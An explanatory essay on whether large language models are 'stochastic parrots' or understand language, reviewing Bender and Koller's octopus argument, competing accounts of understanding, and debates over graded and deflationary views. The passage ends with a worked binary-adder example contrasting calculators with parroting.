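# Parroting or understanding: is it a false choice? Language models compared with calculators and other systems

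## What the two labels claim, and how a choice between them could be false

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and, usually after further training, answers questions, writes programs and holds conversations. Some researchers describe it as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability with no access to what they mean. Others say it understands, at least in part, the language it processes and produces. Public debate tends to treat these as the only two options. Each label combines several claims, and whether there are other options depends on what those claims are.

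### How a language model produces text

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model produces text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector takes up information from the text before it. The vector for "bat" may begin with information about both the animal and the sport, then lose the information about the animal if "baseball" came earlier. A final layer assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

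During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's billions of parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text. The result is a pure language model. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, on the judgements of human raters, and, for "reasoning" models, on writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Many current models also take in images and sound. The original arguments for the parrot label concern the pure language model, and part of the current dispute is over how far they apply to models with further training or other kinds of input.

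### The parrot and the octopus

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, introduced the label. It defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and without any reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means governed by probability.) The first half of this definition describes a mechanism. Its testable version, the strong parrot hypothesis, holds that surface regularities, such as which words occur together, explain everything a language model does. The second half denies any reference to meaning, and the surrounding passage specifies that the text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

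Some of these denials are easier to defend than others. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence as a sympathetic reader. He accepts that the model has no message of its own. He is more careful about the denial concerning the world, arguing that a model has a picture of how people write about the world, which differs from the state of the world. He has the most trouble with the denial about readers, because companies use human raters to help train these systems to suit an imagined reader.

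The argument behind the second half is a year older. It comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. They take meaning to be a relation between language and something outside language. They represent it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the thing a speaker uses the expression to get across. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a window. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. They argue that because such a system is trained only on expressions, it has no signal from which to learn how they pair with intents, and more text of the same kind does not help.

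In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at detecting statistical patterns, but it knows no English at first and cannot visit or see the islands. Over time, O learns to predict B's replies to A and notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then O cuts the cable and replies in B's place.

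As long as A chats about her day, O can pass for B, since small talk requires little beyond coherence. Next A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object and could not build the catapult, but B used to answer similar messages with praise, so O does too. A accepts the reply because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. To help, O would have to connect the words with sticks and bears and reason about them. Bender and Koller argue that O would fail and the deception would be exposed. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and one of its continuations advised punching the bear and running to the store.

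The story contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that success doesn't prove understanding, because in the catapult scene O's reply succeeds without showing any. The second is that a lack of meaning eventually causes failure, as it does in the bear scene. A model that gives sensible advice about the bear would refute the second claim but not the first.

Bender and Koller consider the objection that O, given enough text, could go on producing sensible replies forever. They respond that people keep having new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This describes a lookup table, which stores each question with its answer and computes nothing. But a system that lacks meaning in their sense might instead have extracted a general procedure from the text, a fixed series of steps that gives right answers for cases it never met.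 Elsewhere they let O generalise over words with similar uses, but they don't consider that possibility here.

The other answer concerns a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample runs, and then asked what a given program outputs. Bender and Koller call this test patently unfair to make their point that code does not show what running it does. But as colleagues pointed out to them, real code includes unit tests, which state the result that a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could pick up meaning from these tests, provided that its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It is not obvious why the developer would need to do this. A network that has to predict the text of a unit test does better if it gets the expected result right, even if nobody has told it what a unit test is. Large bodies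 of text contain many such traces of the relation between expressions and what they stand for. These traces are themselves text, though, so a defender of the argument can insist that a printed result is one more form.

### "Three plus five equals"

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue five times. It produced seven, six, a stretch of dialogue with no answer, ten, and five. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", which is a prediction that others could check.

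The prediction has not held up well. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3, the next model in the series, solved mathematics problems of the kind found in school exams and wrote out intermediate steps. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that level of mathematics depended on specialised training, so the results are weak evidence about a pure language model. GPT-3 is closer to a pure language model, although Keller and Eisenmann do not separate its original version from the ones that OpenAI trained further. A correct answer to a single sum would be weak evidence against parroting anyway, because "Three plus five equals eight" must occur many times in any large collection of text, and a system could print "eight" by parroting, that is, by repeating a stored example.

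Bender and Koller chose the sum because they thought that it required interpreting language into an external world, here arithmetic. If a system trained on text alone gets sums right, then either text can teach that interpretation or sums do not need it. They had considered a similar possibility for translation, because some researchers had begun to train systems on separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They wrote that if such systems ever matched those trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and the consequence might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender of their view could say the same about arithmetic, but each time a defender does this, one more task stops counting as a test of meaning, and the bear scene loses some of its force. The defender also concedes that a system may do a demanding job reliably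 without understanding and without a stored answer for each case.

### What the authors said in 2026

Salvaggio notes that Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who wrote the 2021 paper with two others, returned to it in 2026. Mitchell, who had signed it as Shmargaret Shmitchell, published "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot", and Bender published "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions".

According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell narrows the claim by separating language models from "AI systems" and saying that the systems are not stochastic parrots. She also says the phrase is meant to keep people out of "anthropomorphic traps", the habit of treating software as a person. The essay agrees that this habit is a problem but disputes that the phrase was originally meant to make that point, which the 2021 paper makes separately, in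 the paragraph after the definition.

*When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), which opposes the label, draws a similar distinction. It says that "parrot" described the raw next-token predictor when further training was still new, and that today's models are nothing like it. So a defender and an opponent of the label agree on what it first applied to but draw different conclusions. Salvaggio does not accept the distinction. He grants that a chatbot is more useful if it can look up a live timetable, but he says the train's status reaches the model as more text, and he sees little change at the level of meaning.

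Bender herself still held to her 2020 argument that year. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she said that language models only manipulate form. Readers supply the meaning by reflex, she argued, because with human writing they always have to guess what the author meant. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she added that companies deliberately strengthen the illusion with first-person pronouns and animated dots that suggest somebody is typing. She concluded that there is no mind behind the text and that readers only imagine one.

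That conclusion goes further than the 2020 argument. Bender and Koller exempted systems whose training data include more than form. They allowed that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from reading-comprehension tests that mark how one passage bears on another, and that pictures or records of interaction could supply more. Current chatbots have been trained on human ratings and often on images, which are roughly these kinds of data. How much meaning, if any, they learned this way is an open question that the octopus thought experiment cannot settle.

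### Five accounts of understanding

The label "understanding" is even less precise. Keller and Eisenmann observe that the term has no agreed definition, and the debate over LLMs involves at least five accounts of it.

The first account treats understanding as an ability. To understand Java, for example, it is enough to be able to tell what an unfamiliar program will output. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, calls this position pragmatism and describes it as requiring no internal representations. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which takes the pragmatist side, describes the ability as marshalling skills "wisely and appropriately", but warns that doing something correctly is not by itself evidence of it. The boldest claims for LLMs rest on this account, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas's statement, cited in the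 same paper, that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense".

Others look for an internal model, a structure inside the system that corresponds to what the words are about. A system asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might have stored "Austin" as the likely continuation, or it might represent Texas on the way to the answer. Keller and Eisenmann recount that researchers who traced the activity inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it resolved Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. Whether the system understands depends on that route under this account, but not under an ability account.

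On a more demanding account, understanding requires a grasp of reasons. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer characterise it as causal knowledge about concepts. For example, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. Someone who understands why she believes this will also see that she wouldn't if the bag were transparent. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tried such variants on GPT-3.5, and in many of his examples it passed the original test but failed the altered one. Keller and Eisenmann note that later work found many of these errors disappear once the prompt states what transparency implies. Some of the failures may therefore come from limited knowledge of bags rather than an inability to track beliefs.

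The fourth account locates understanding in a person's standing in a community that holds speakers responsible for what they say, rather than in the head. A pharmacist who tells a patient that two drugs are safe together can be asked for her reasons, and she is answerable if the advice is wrong. A chatbot may print the same sentence, but someone else has to answer for it. Salvaggio similarly describes the parrot as producing fluent text without informed intention or accountability. For a related reason, Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, warn that describing a system as an agent hides the people who build and use it. An experiment on child development that Bender and Koller cite bears on the account indirectly. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who attended to the same object with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen.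 This shows how children enter a language community, but not that understanding consists in membership.

Finally, some people use "understanding" to mean a conscious experience. Bender described this experience to El País when explaining why chatbots are convincing. She said that when we know a language well, we stop noticing its form and experience the meaning directly. We have this experience when we hear "the soup is hot" in our own language, but not in one we don't know. Technical work mostly does not address it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* mentions in a footnote that subjective experience may be necessary for understanding, but does not pursue the question.

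A system can satisfy one account of understanding and fail another. Keller and Eisenmann report a recent framework in which a machine may understand on an ability account, because its behaviour is satisfactory, but not on a model-based account, because nothing inside it is satisfactory.

### Four ways the choice could fail

A choice between two labels is sound when exactly one of them applies. If "parrot" means only "system without understanding", and "understanding" has one agreed sense, then exactly one label applies to every system as a matter of logic. But the 2021 definition also includes "recombines stored patterns by probability", which is a claim about mechanism. Neither that claim nor "does not understand" implies the other, and people who switch between them can give evidence for one and conclude the other. Once "parrot" includes the claim about mechanism, the choice can be false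 in any of four ways.

*Both labels apply.* One system may repeat in some cases and understand in others, or repeat material that it also understands. GPT-4 did as well as people on published tests of reasoning about false beliefs, but critics objected that the tests had probably been in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann report that when a research assistant wrote forty new tests to rule out memory, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Stored answers could have helped on the old tests while some more general capacity handled the new ones. Showing that the choice is false in this way requires evidence of both repetition and understanding in the same system, and evidence against one does not count as evidence for the other.

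*Neither label applies.* A system can get an answer without either repeating or understanding, as a pocket calculator does. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored well on a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Bender and Koller cite work showing that it relied on overlap between the two sentences, and that it scored below chance on examples designed so that this method would fail. BERT was using a heuristic, a rule that works for some inputs and fails for others. It applied the rule to sentences it had never seen, so it was not repeating, but hardly anyone would call this understanding.

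*Several dimensions are merged into one.* Keller and Eisenmann object to treating cognition as something that a machine either has at the human level or lacks, and they propose a continuum instead. A continuum allows for partial success, but it has a single dimension, and the five accounts do not obviously fit on one. A chatbot could rank high on ability, have a patchy internal model and have no standing among accountable speakers, so its place on the continuum would depend on which of these was being measured. The parrot definition also merges dimensions. Finding a model of the world inside an LLM would refute one of its three denials, but not the denial of communicative intent.

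*The terms have no fixed sense.* This is worse than merging questions, because merged questions can be answered once somebody separates them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes the parrot critique as refuted on some interpretations, valid on others and confused throughout because nobody defined it clearly. The critique can be read in as many as seven ways. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly complains that people use the field's name as if it referred to one coherent set of technologies. If two people agree on everything a system does and everything inside it but still disagree about the word, that is a sign the word has no fixed sense. Bender and Inie revive a remedy that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. A programmer who has named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034", then see whether he can still convince anyone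 that it implements some part of understanding.

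## Arguments about the concepts themselves

### Seven claims under one label

In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, David Manheim distinguishes seven readings of what people might be asserting when they call a language model a stochastic parrot. He gives each reading a name and a state of health, a reference to the Monty Python sketch about a dead parrot.

| Name | Claim | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
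| Markovian | A language model is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. | Dead, and never alive |
| Optimization-artifact | Its competence is a brittle by-product of training and collapses on unfamiliar inputs. | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | The process that produces its answers is of the wrong kind to count as reasoning. | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | It cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters stop changing after training. | Dead |
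| Teleological | It has no goals of its own. | Ill |
| Social normative | Nobody can hold it to account, so it takes no part in giving and asking for reasons. | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | It lacks something that no computation can supply, such as consciousness or a soul. | Unkillable |

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, a system could revise its beliefs and pursue goals even though nobody could hold it to account. Evidence against one claim therefore may not count against the others, and Manheim concludes that there is no single argument to refute. He adds that the ambiguity lets people who object to language models for quite different reasons unite behind the phrase, and lets a critic who loses on one reading switch to another without admitting it.

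A defender of the label can accept all this and pick one claim, such as that the system can't revise its beliefs. Whether it can is a valid either-or question once somebody has said what revising a belief involves. So the ambiguity shows that the popular question is badly put, but not that each of the seven more precise questions is a false choice. That depends on the individual verdicts, some of which were reached too quickly.

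Manheim states that language models are not Markovian and that even GPT-2 had internal states that no Markov process could describe. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove the opposite. For a model that has a vocabulary of T tokens and can take in at most K tokens at once, they treat every possible text of up to K tokens as one state, which gives on the order of T^K states. Each time the model adds a token, the chain moves to the text that includes it, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out. The next state depends only on the present one, so this is a Markov chain. The proof makes no assumption about what happens inside the model, so it covers GPT-2 as well.

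Being a Markov chain is compatible with both parroting and following a general procedure. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a string of zeros and ones in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. With two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so the whole chain fits into a 14-by-14 grid of probabilities. Somebody who saw only the grid could not tell how the network computes those probabilities. A lookup table with a row for each of the eight full windows could produce them, and so could a procedure that adds the three digits and checks whether the sum is even.

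A real model such as GPT-3 can't have stored a table with a count for every transition. Its Markov chain has roughly 10^9632 transitions with a probability above zero, and it saw only about 5 × 10^11 tokens in training. It could still have relied on a heuristic that ignores most of the text. Manheim has good grounds to reject the idea that a language model works like the older n-gram models, which count how often a word follows the few words before it. One of his readers objected that the 2021 paper never made that claim. The paper describes big steps from n-gram models to current ones, and according to this reader, it says only that a pure language model predicts how likely a token is, given its context.

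In *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, the AI researcher Reuben Cohn-Gordon calls the stochastic parrot a prime example of a "deepity". This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for a claim that seems profound because listeners shift between two readings, one that is true but trivial and another that would be momentous if true but is false. On the trivial reading, a model produces words as a probabilistic function of earlier words, which Cohn-Gordon thinks one could also say of a person. On the momentous reading, ChatGPT has no grasp of communicative intent and so can respond correctly only in limited cases where it has seen the question. He considers this obviously false. When he asked for a translation into the language of the country whose capital is Madrid, ChatGPT gave him a correct Spanish sentence. But the momentous reading combines two claims. The Spanish sentence is some evidence that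 ChatGPT can handle questions it hasn't seen, but much weaker evidence that it grasps communicative intent, because a critic can say, as Bender and Koller were prepared to say about translation, that the task turned out not to require that grasp.

Manheim's verdict on the frozen claim also needs a qualification. He calls the claim dead because models can pick up a new task or a correction from the conversation, and because newer systems have external storage. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a more careful version, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to change her beliefs in response to strong contrary evidence. They reply that a model's temporary internal activity changes during a conversation, even though its parameters don't. They grant that the models they discuss keep none of these changes afterwards. So models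 can take in new evidence, but any system with fixed parameters and no memory between conversations loses what people tell it when the conversation ends. Manheim regards this as an engineering limitation, which seems right, but it still affects what such a system can be said to believe.

The same reader also pointed out that none of his seven claims concerns grounding, the connection between words and things outside language, although the octopus story is mainly about that. One argument for requiring grounding is that an internal state can stand for cats only if cats cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein give two answers. First, cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so cats do cause the model's internal state, though indirectly. Second, a state can stand for something that doesn't cause it. A barometer indicates a coming storm even though the storm doesn't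 move the needle, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, use a similar idea to reject the choice between manipulating symbols and knowing about the world. People have put what they know into texts for centuries, so relations between words are not independent of relations between things. New knowledge also commonly rests on older knowledge rather than on direct contact, as with anything we learn about Julius Caesar. A system that tracks how words are related may therefore come to know about the world. The weak point is that Gomes and Shyam define knowledge as justified true belief, which requires the system to have beliefs. An encyclopaedia contains knowledge in some sense, but it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein are fairly sure that language models represent the world, but they think the evidence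 leaves open whether the models have beliefs and desires, partly because a slight change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Grounding through text is therefore possible, but it does not by itself show that the model has knowledge, rather than just the texts it was trained on.

### Degrees of understanding, and what it is understanding of

A separate argument is that a yes-or-no question would be wrong even if a clear definition removed the ambiguity, because understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it going around. In a classroom this counts as understanding why. In an undergraduate astrophysics seminar it might not, and a student who does well in the seminar might fall short among specialists. If the child's answer falls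 short in the seminar, that is because the standard is higher, not because the child understands nothing.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, object that many tests given to LLMs allow only a pass or a fail, whereas the capacity for thought is a continuum. They make two suggestions, which are sensible whether or not one thinks LLMs are parrots. The first is to look at how confident a model was in a wrong answer, such as 51%, rather than only at the fact that it erred. The second is to run a model several times on the same item, as psychologists put one item to many people.

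Even if understanding comes in degrees, it does not follow that "understands or merely parrots" is a false choice, because some graded concepts have a sharp lower limit. Speed comes in degrees, but an object at rest has none, so "moving or not moving" is a sound choice. Tallness has no such limit, because there is no exact height at which a person starts to be tall.

Wei's logic treats understanding as a matter of degree, like speed. It numbers the levels of understanding why something is so. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, some higher level is typical of scientists, and ideal understanding would meet the standard at every level. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones for the same question. Each explanation has a grade, which determines the levels it can support. Suppose someone knows that a forest burned down but not whether lightning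 or arson caused it. The only explanation that fits everything she considers possible is "lightning or arson". In Wei's system, an either-or explanation always has a lower grade than its parts (unless they are already at zero), because it doesn't identify the cause. If both parts have grade 1, the combination has grade 0, which is too low to support even minimal understanding.

Understanding can come in degrees and still be entirely absent in some cases. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980, when he replied to the appeal to degrees that there can still be clear cases of no understanding at all. People who call a language model a parrot usually mean that it has no understanding, so the fact that understanding has degrees can't by itself refute them.

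The minimum for understanding is harder to identify, and Wei does not claim to have found it. The levels are an idealisation, and the logic leaves each application to specify what makes one standard stronger than another. A child may have heard that faulty wiring caused a fire but be unable to explain how wiring starts one. This child could reach Wei's level 1, which corresponds to what earlier logics called knowing why. But philosophers use the same case to show that a person can know why something happened without understanding why, which would put the minimum above level 1. A system that repeats a correct explanation from its training data is in a similar position to the child. Two people could agree about everything such a system can do, yet one could call it minimal understanding and the other parroting, because the label at this end of the scale depends on where each person sets the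 minimum.

Epistemologists also distinguish between understanding that something is the case, understanding why it is, and understanding a subject. A patient may understand that she must not take two drugs together, her pharmacist may understand why, and a pharmacologist understands pharmacology. The question of whether ChatGPT understands does not specify what is to be understood. In Wei's logic, "one agent understands better than another" would not be a well-formed comparison. One can only compare how well they understand why a particular thing is so, and the order may be reversed for another question.

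The existence of several abilities is a stronger objection to a single scale than the existence of degrees. Van Dijk and colleagues support their continuum by noting that people who excel at logic may be terrible composers or struggle to recognise what others intend. That is a good reason not to set a single threshold for thought in general, but it also counts against their continuum, because several abilities do not fit on one line. Keller and Eisenmann's continuum has the same problem.

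### If learning from patterns rules out understanding

Goldstein and Levinstein object to a common argument behind the parrot label, that language models don't understand because they learn statistical patterns. They say this overgeneralises, because human cognition also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning. Gomes and Shyam point to a proposal from psycholinguists that people continually predict the words they are about to hear. People understand, so learning from patterns can't rule out understanding.

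One could instead accept the conclusion. Manheim mentions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that humans are general reasoners. But few people who call language models parrots want to say the same about humans, and for them the objection succeeds against the premise as it stands.

Goldstein and Levinstein add an argument about training. A system trained only to predict the next word may still learn to do more than predict. Some understanding of physics would help it predict the text of a physics textbook, so training could select for that understanding as a means to better prediction. Evolution is a rough parallel, since it selected for reproduction and produced eyes. The argument shows only that training could produce understanding, and whether it has done so in a particular model depends on what happens inside that model.

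The obvious way to rescue the parrot argument is to narrow its premise to the claim that patterns of text alone are not enough for understanding. Human learning is then no longer a counterexample, because children learn from patterns but never from text alone. As van Dijk and colleagues describe the objection, children also see, touch and move things, get responses from their caregivers, and need far less language than a model does. Other researchers have compared a language model to a child who has only a radio to learn from.

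Bender's own response is sharper. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) takes up the question of how anyone knows that the person they are talking to isn't a stochastic parrot, and answers it with definitions of dehumanisation, the treatment of people as less than human. There may be good reasons to find the comparison offensive, but they do not show which step of the overgeneralisation argument is mistaken. Bender (2026) responds more specifically, in slides, to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who used the writings of blind and Deafblind people to argue that no particular sense is necessary for having concepts. She replies that he can't show that language models are like people, who have inner lives and relationships.

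Bender is right that the analogy with Deafblind people fails, and it also fails on logical grounds. A person can do without sight, or without both sight and hearing, but it does not follow that a system can do without every sense at once. A Deafblind person still has touch, movement and a family. Bender's reply, however, only identifies a difference. She still needs to argue that inner lives and relationships are necessary for understanding, and do not just happen to accompany it in people.

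Goldstein and Levinstein call the narrower appeal to missing senses fragile, because it depends on a limitation that some models don't have. Models that process both pictures and text use much the same architecture as text-only ones, and Google's PaLM-E, which connects a language model to a robotic limb, could pick up a bag of potato chips on request. A critic can reply that looking at stored pictures is very different from growing up among people. That may be true, but the dispute is then about how much and what kind of contact with the world a learner needs. That question allows many answers, and both sides accept learning from patterns.

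### Deciding in advance or judging by behaviour

In a 2022 essay, *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott sorts the participants in this debate by the evidence they would accept. Some hold that language models cannot understand by definition, because they lack something that understanding requires. Trott calls this axiomatic rejection, and his main example is Bender and Koller's statement that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Others apply the duck test, which holds that if a model behaves as though it understands, it probably does.

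Each attitude has a consequence that its holders may not like. Someone who rejects machine understanding on principle has to discard every test that a language model passes, including tests that psychologists use on people. A duck tester may be comfortable saying that a model understands when it works out what a pronoun refers to, but Trott and his colleagues also found that GPT-3 approached human performance on a false-belief task. She then has to decide whether GPT-3 attributes beliefs to others or has beliefs itself, and how many such tasks a model must pass, and how well.

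The two camps talk past each other partly because they interpret the same results differently. When a model succeeds at something new, people who apply the duck test, which judges understanding by behaviour, count the success in the model's favour. Their opponents count it against the test, so each new result confirms what both sides already thought. The two sides also define "understanding" differently, one by what a system does and the other by how it is built and connected to the world.

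Cohn-Gordon finds a philosophical argument for the duck test in Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a tourist being shown the colleges and departments of Oxford and then asking where the university is, though there is no further building to find. Ryle thought it was similarly a mistake to look for an ingredient of intelligence beyond intelligent behaviour. Van Dijk and colleagues take a related position. They say we attribute understanding to other people because it lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work, and they ask when it would be useful to do the same for LLMs.

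An example from Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, shows what a pure duck test misses. A program offers three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. Somebody types "red circle on the sea", and the program produces the right picture. Nobody would say that it understands English, because it only has to match the words against fixed options. Havlík worries that there is no independent criterion for deciding whether a system understands or only behaves as if it did. But in this example we decide quite easily by looking at how the program works. It can produce only 27 pictures, and we can predict that it will fail when somebody asks for a purple shape. Looking at the mechanism tells us what the system will do in cases we haven't tried, so it is not a search for Ryle's extra building.

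Trott calls himself a duck tester at heart, but he wants theories of understanding to guide the tests, and he doubts that understanding is all or nothing. This leaves room to propose a necessary condition for understanding without deciding in advance whether LLMs meet it. For example, one can hold that understanding a story requires a situation model (a mental representation of what is going on in the story, as opposed to its wording) and then investigate whether an LLM has one. Even Bender and Koller don't fit the label perfectly. Trott praises them for saying what would at least partly satisfy their requirement, and they also predicted which questions a pure language model would fail to answer. A position can't be tested if its proponent names a missing ingredient but refuses to say what would count as having it.

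### Whether the cognitive words should go

Deflationists propose that we stop using the disputed words, and Bender and Inie argue for this on practical grounds. They object to verbs such as "think", "recognize" and "understand", and to nouns such as "reasoning" and "skills". They also object to words for failure such as "ignored", which suggests that a system could have paid attention to an instruction. They argue that such words make people trust systems more than they should, and cite research in which people associated higher competence with "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". They propose describing what people use a system for, and asking what a model is "good for" rather than what it is "good at", since "good at" credits it with a skill.

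Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think that the deflationist's advice to do without words like "understanding" and "parroting" cannot work for anyone who has to decide whether to trust an output. They also reject the view, which they say is more often practised than defended, that it doesn't matter whether a model understands as long as its results are good. In their central example, an AI model proposes an intriguing diagnosis for a perplexing case, and the doctor has to decide how far to rely on it. She would like to know whether the model has grasped how the causes, symptoms and treatments of the disease are connected or is merely parroting medical language. If she followed the deflationist's advice, she would have to try to settle the matter without such words.

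A mathematical description of how a language model produces each token doesn't help someone decide whether to trust its diagnosis, because the description is equally true when the diagnosis is absurd. Calling the process "pattern-matching" doesn't help for the same reason. That person needs to separate pattern-matching that deserves trust from pattern-matching that doesn't, and the natural way is to ask whether the patterns follow the causal structure of the disease or only which words tend to appear together.

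A high test score is limited evidence that a model will diagnose a particular patient correctly. A model could score 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnoses partly by exploiting superficial cues in the test cases, while another could get the same score without using them. A doctor who consults a model about an unusual case could look instead at its record on real patients similar to hers. But which patients are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she is trying to find out.

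The doctor needs something that persists from old cases to new ones, and it has to be in the process that produces the answers, so she asks about that process. Would the model's answer change with the factors that make a difference to the disease? Would it stay the same if the description changed but the medical facts did not? Does the diagnosis fit with what the model says about complications and treatment? Has the model reduced many cases to an underlying rule? Queloz and Beckmann observe that philosophers have proposed each of these as a mark of understanding. The doctor has avoided the word "understanding", but she is drawing the same distinction and the same conclusions from it about whom or what to trust. Queloz and Beckmann call this the reintroduction argument.

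In one case, researchers could examine how a model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had to name one other symptom to ask about. It named visual disturbances, which is a good answer because the signs point to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that the words in the prompt activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. So the answer did not come straight from words that often accompany "visual disturbances". But this is evidence about only one answer. The method also reconstructs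 the model's computation only approximately, and doctors seeing patients have nothing like it available.

The reintroduction argument does seem to show that deflationists need some distinction among outputs that "it's all statistics" can't provide. It is less clear that the distinction has to be understanding. We trust a good thermometer and distrust a broken one, and we can explain the difference by looking inside them, but we don't say that the good one understands temperature. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a thermometer has no complicated domain to keep track of, whereas the doctor's questions concern many connected facts. Even so, the ordinary word "understanding" has implications that the doctor doesn't need. If she says that a colleague has understood the case, she normally assumes that he means what he says and will answer for it. Her four questions don't establish that either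 is true of the model.

The two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to. Queloz and Beckmann agree that the human concept of understanding does not fit language models unchanged. They want to keep some of its implications and drop others, and they propose a "polyphonic" conception for systems in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to an answer. Bender and Inie endorse McDermott's advice about neutral names, which still allows a programmer to argue that a program implements part of understanding. The preeclampsia study comes close to making that argument. Bender and Inie could accept its findings and still reasonably worry that a patient who reads "the AI understands your condition" will infer far more than the researchers found.

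The doctor's distinction is also narrower than the one in the public debate. It separates individual outputs, perhaps from the same model, rather than sorting language models into those that understand and those that parrot. It also doesn't exactly match the distinction between understanding and repetition. Queloz and Beckmann chose an unusual case, where the model could not have found the answer ready-made. If the doctor had asked for the standard dose of a common drug, a model that repeated the figure from a reliable textbook would also have deserved her trust, and she might prefer that figure to one the model had worked out itself.

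## Calculators

Calculators are the most familiar counterexample to the idea that a system must either parrot or understand. A doctor who uses a pocket calculator to multiply a dose by a patient's weight trusts the answer, but she doesn't suppose that the calculator understands medicine or even multiplication. The calculator isn't repeating a stored answer either. Philosophers have disputed nearly every step of this argument, including whether calculators calculate.

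### Three ways to answer 7 + 5

Suppose that a bird, a lookup table and an electronic adder all give the answer 12 to the question 7 + 5.

The bird has learned through many rewards to peck a key marked "12" when its trainer holds up a card that reads "7 + 5". If the card reads "7 + 6", the bird may peck the same key or another one, but nothing in its training makes 13 the more likely choice. The lookup table is a memory chip with one entry for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For 7 and 5, it finds the entry 12 and displays it.

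The adder works in binary, where the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and eights, so 7 is 0111 (4 + 2 + 1) and 5 is 0101 (4 + 1). Each column has a unit with three inputs: the two digits in that column and the carry from the column to its right. The unit writes 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and otherwise writes 0. It passes a carry of 1 to the next column if at least two of its inputs are 1.

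| Column | Digit of 7 | Digit of 5 | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The written digits, from the eights column down to the ones, are 1100. So 0111 + 0101 = 1100, which is 8 + 4, or 12.

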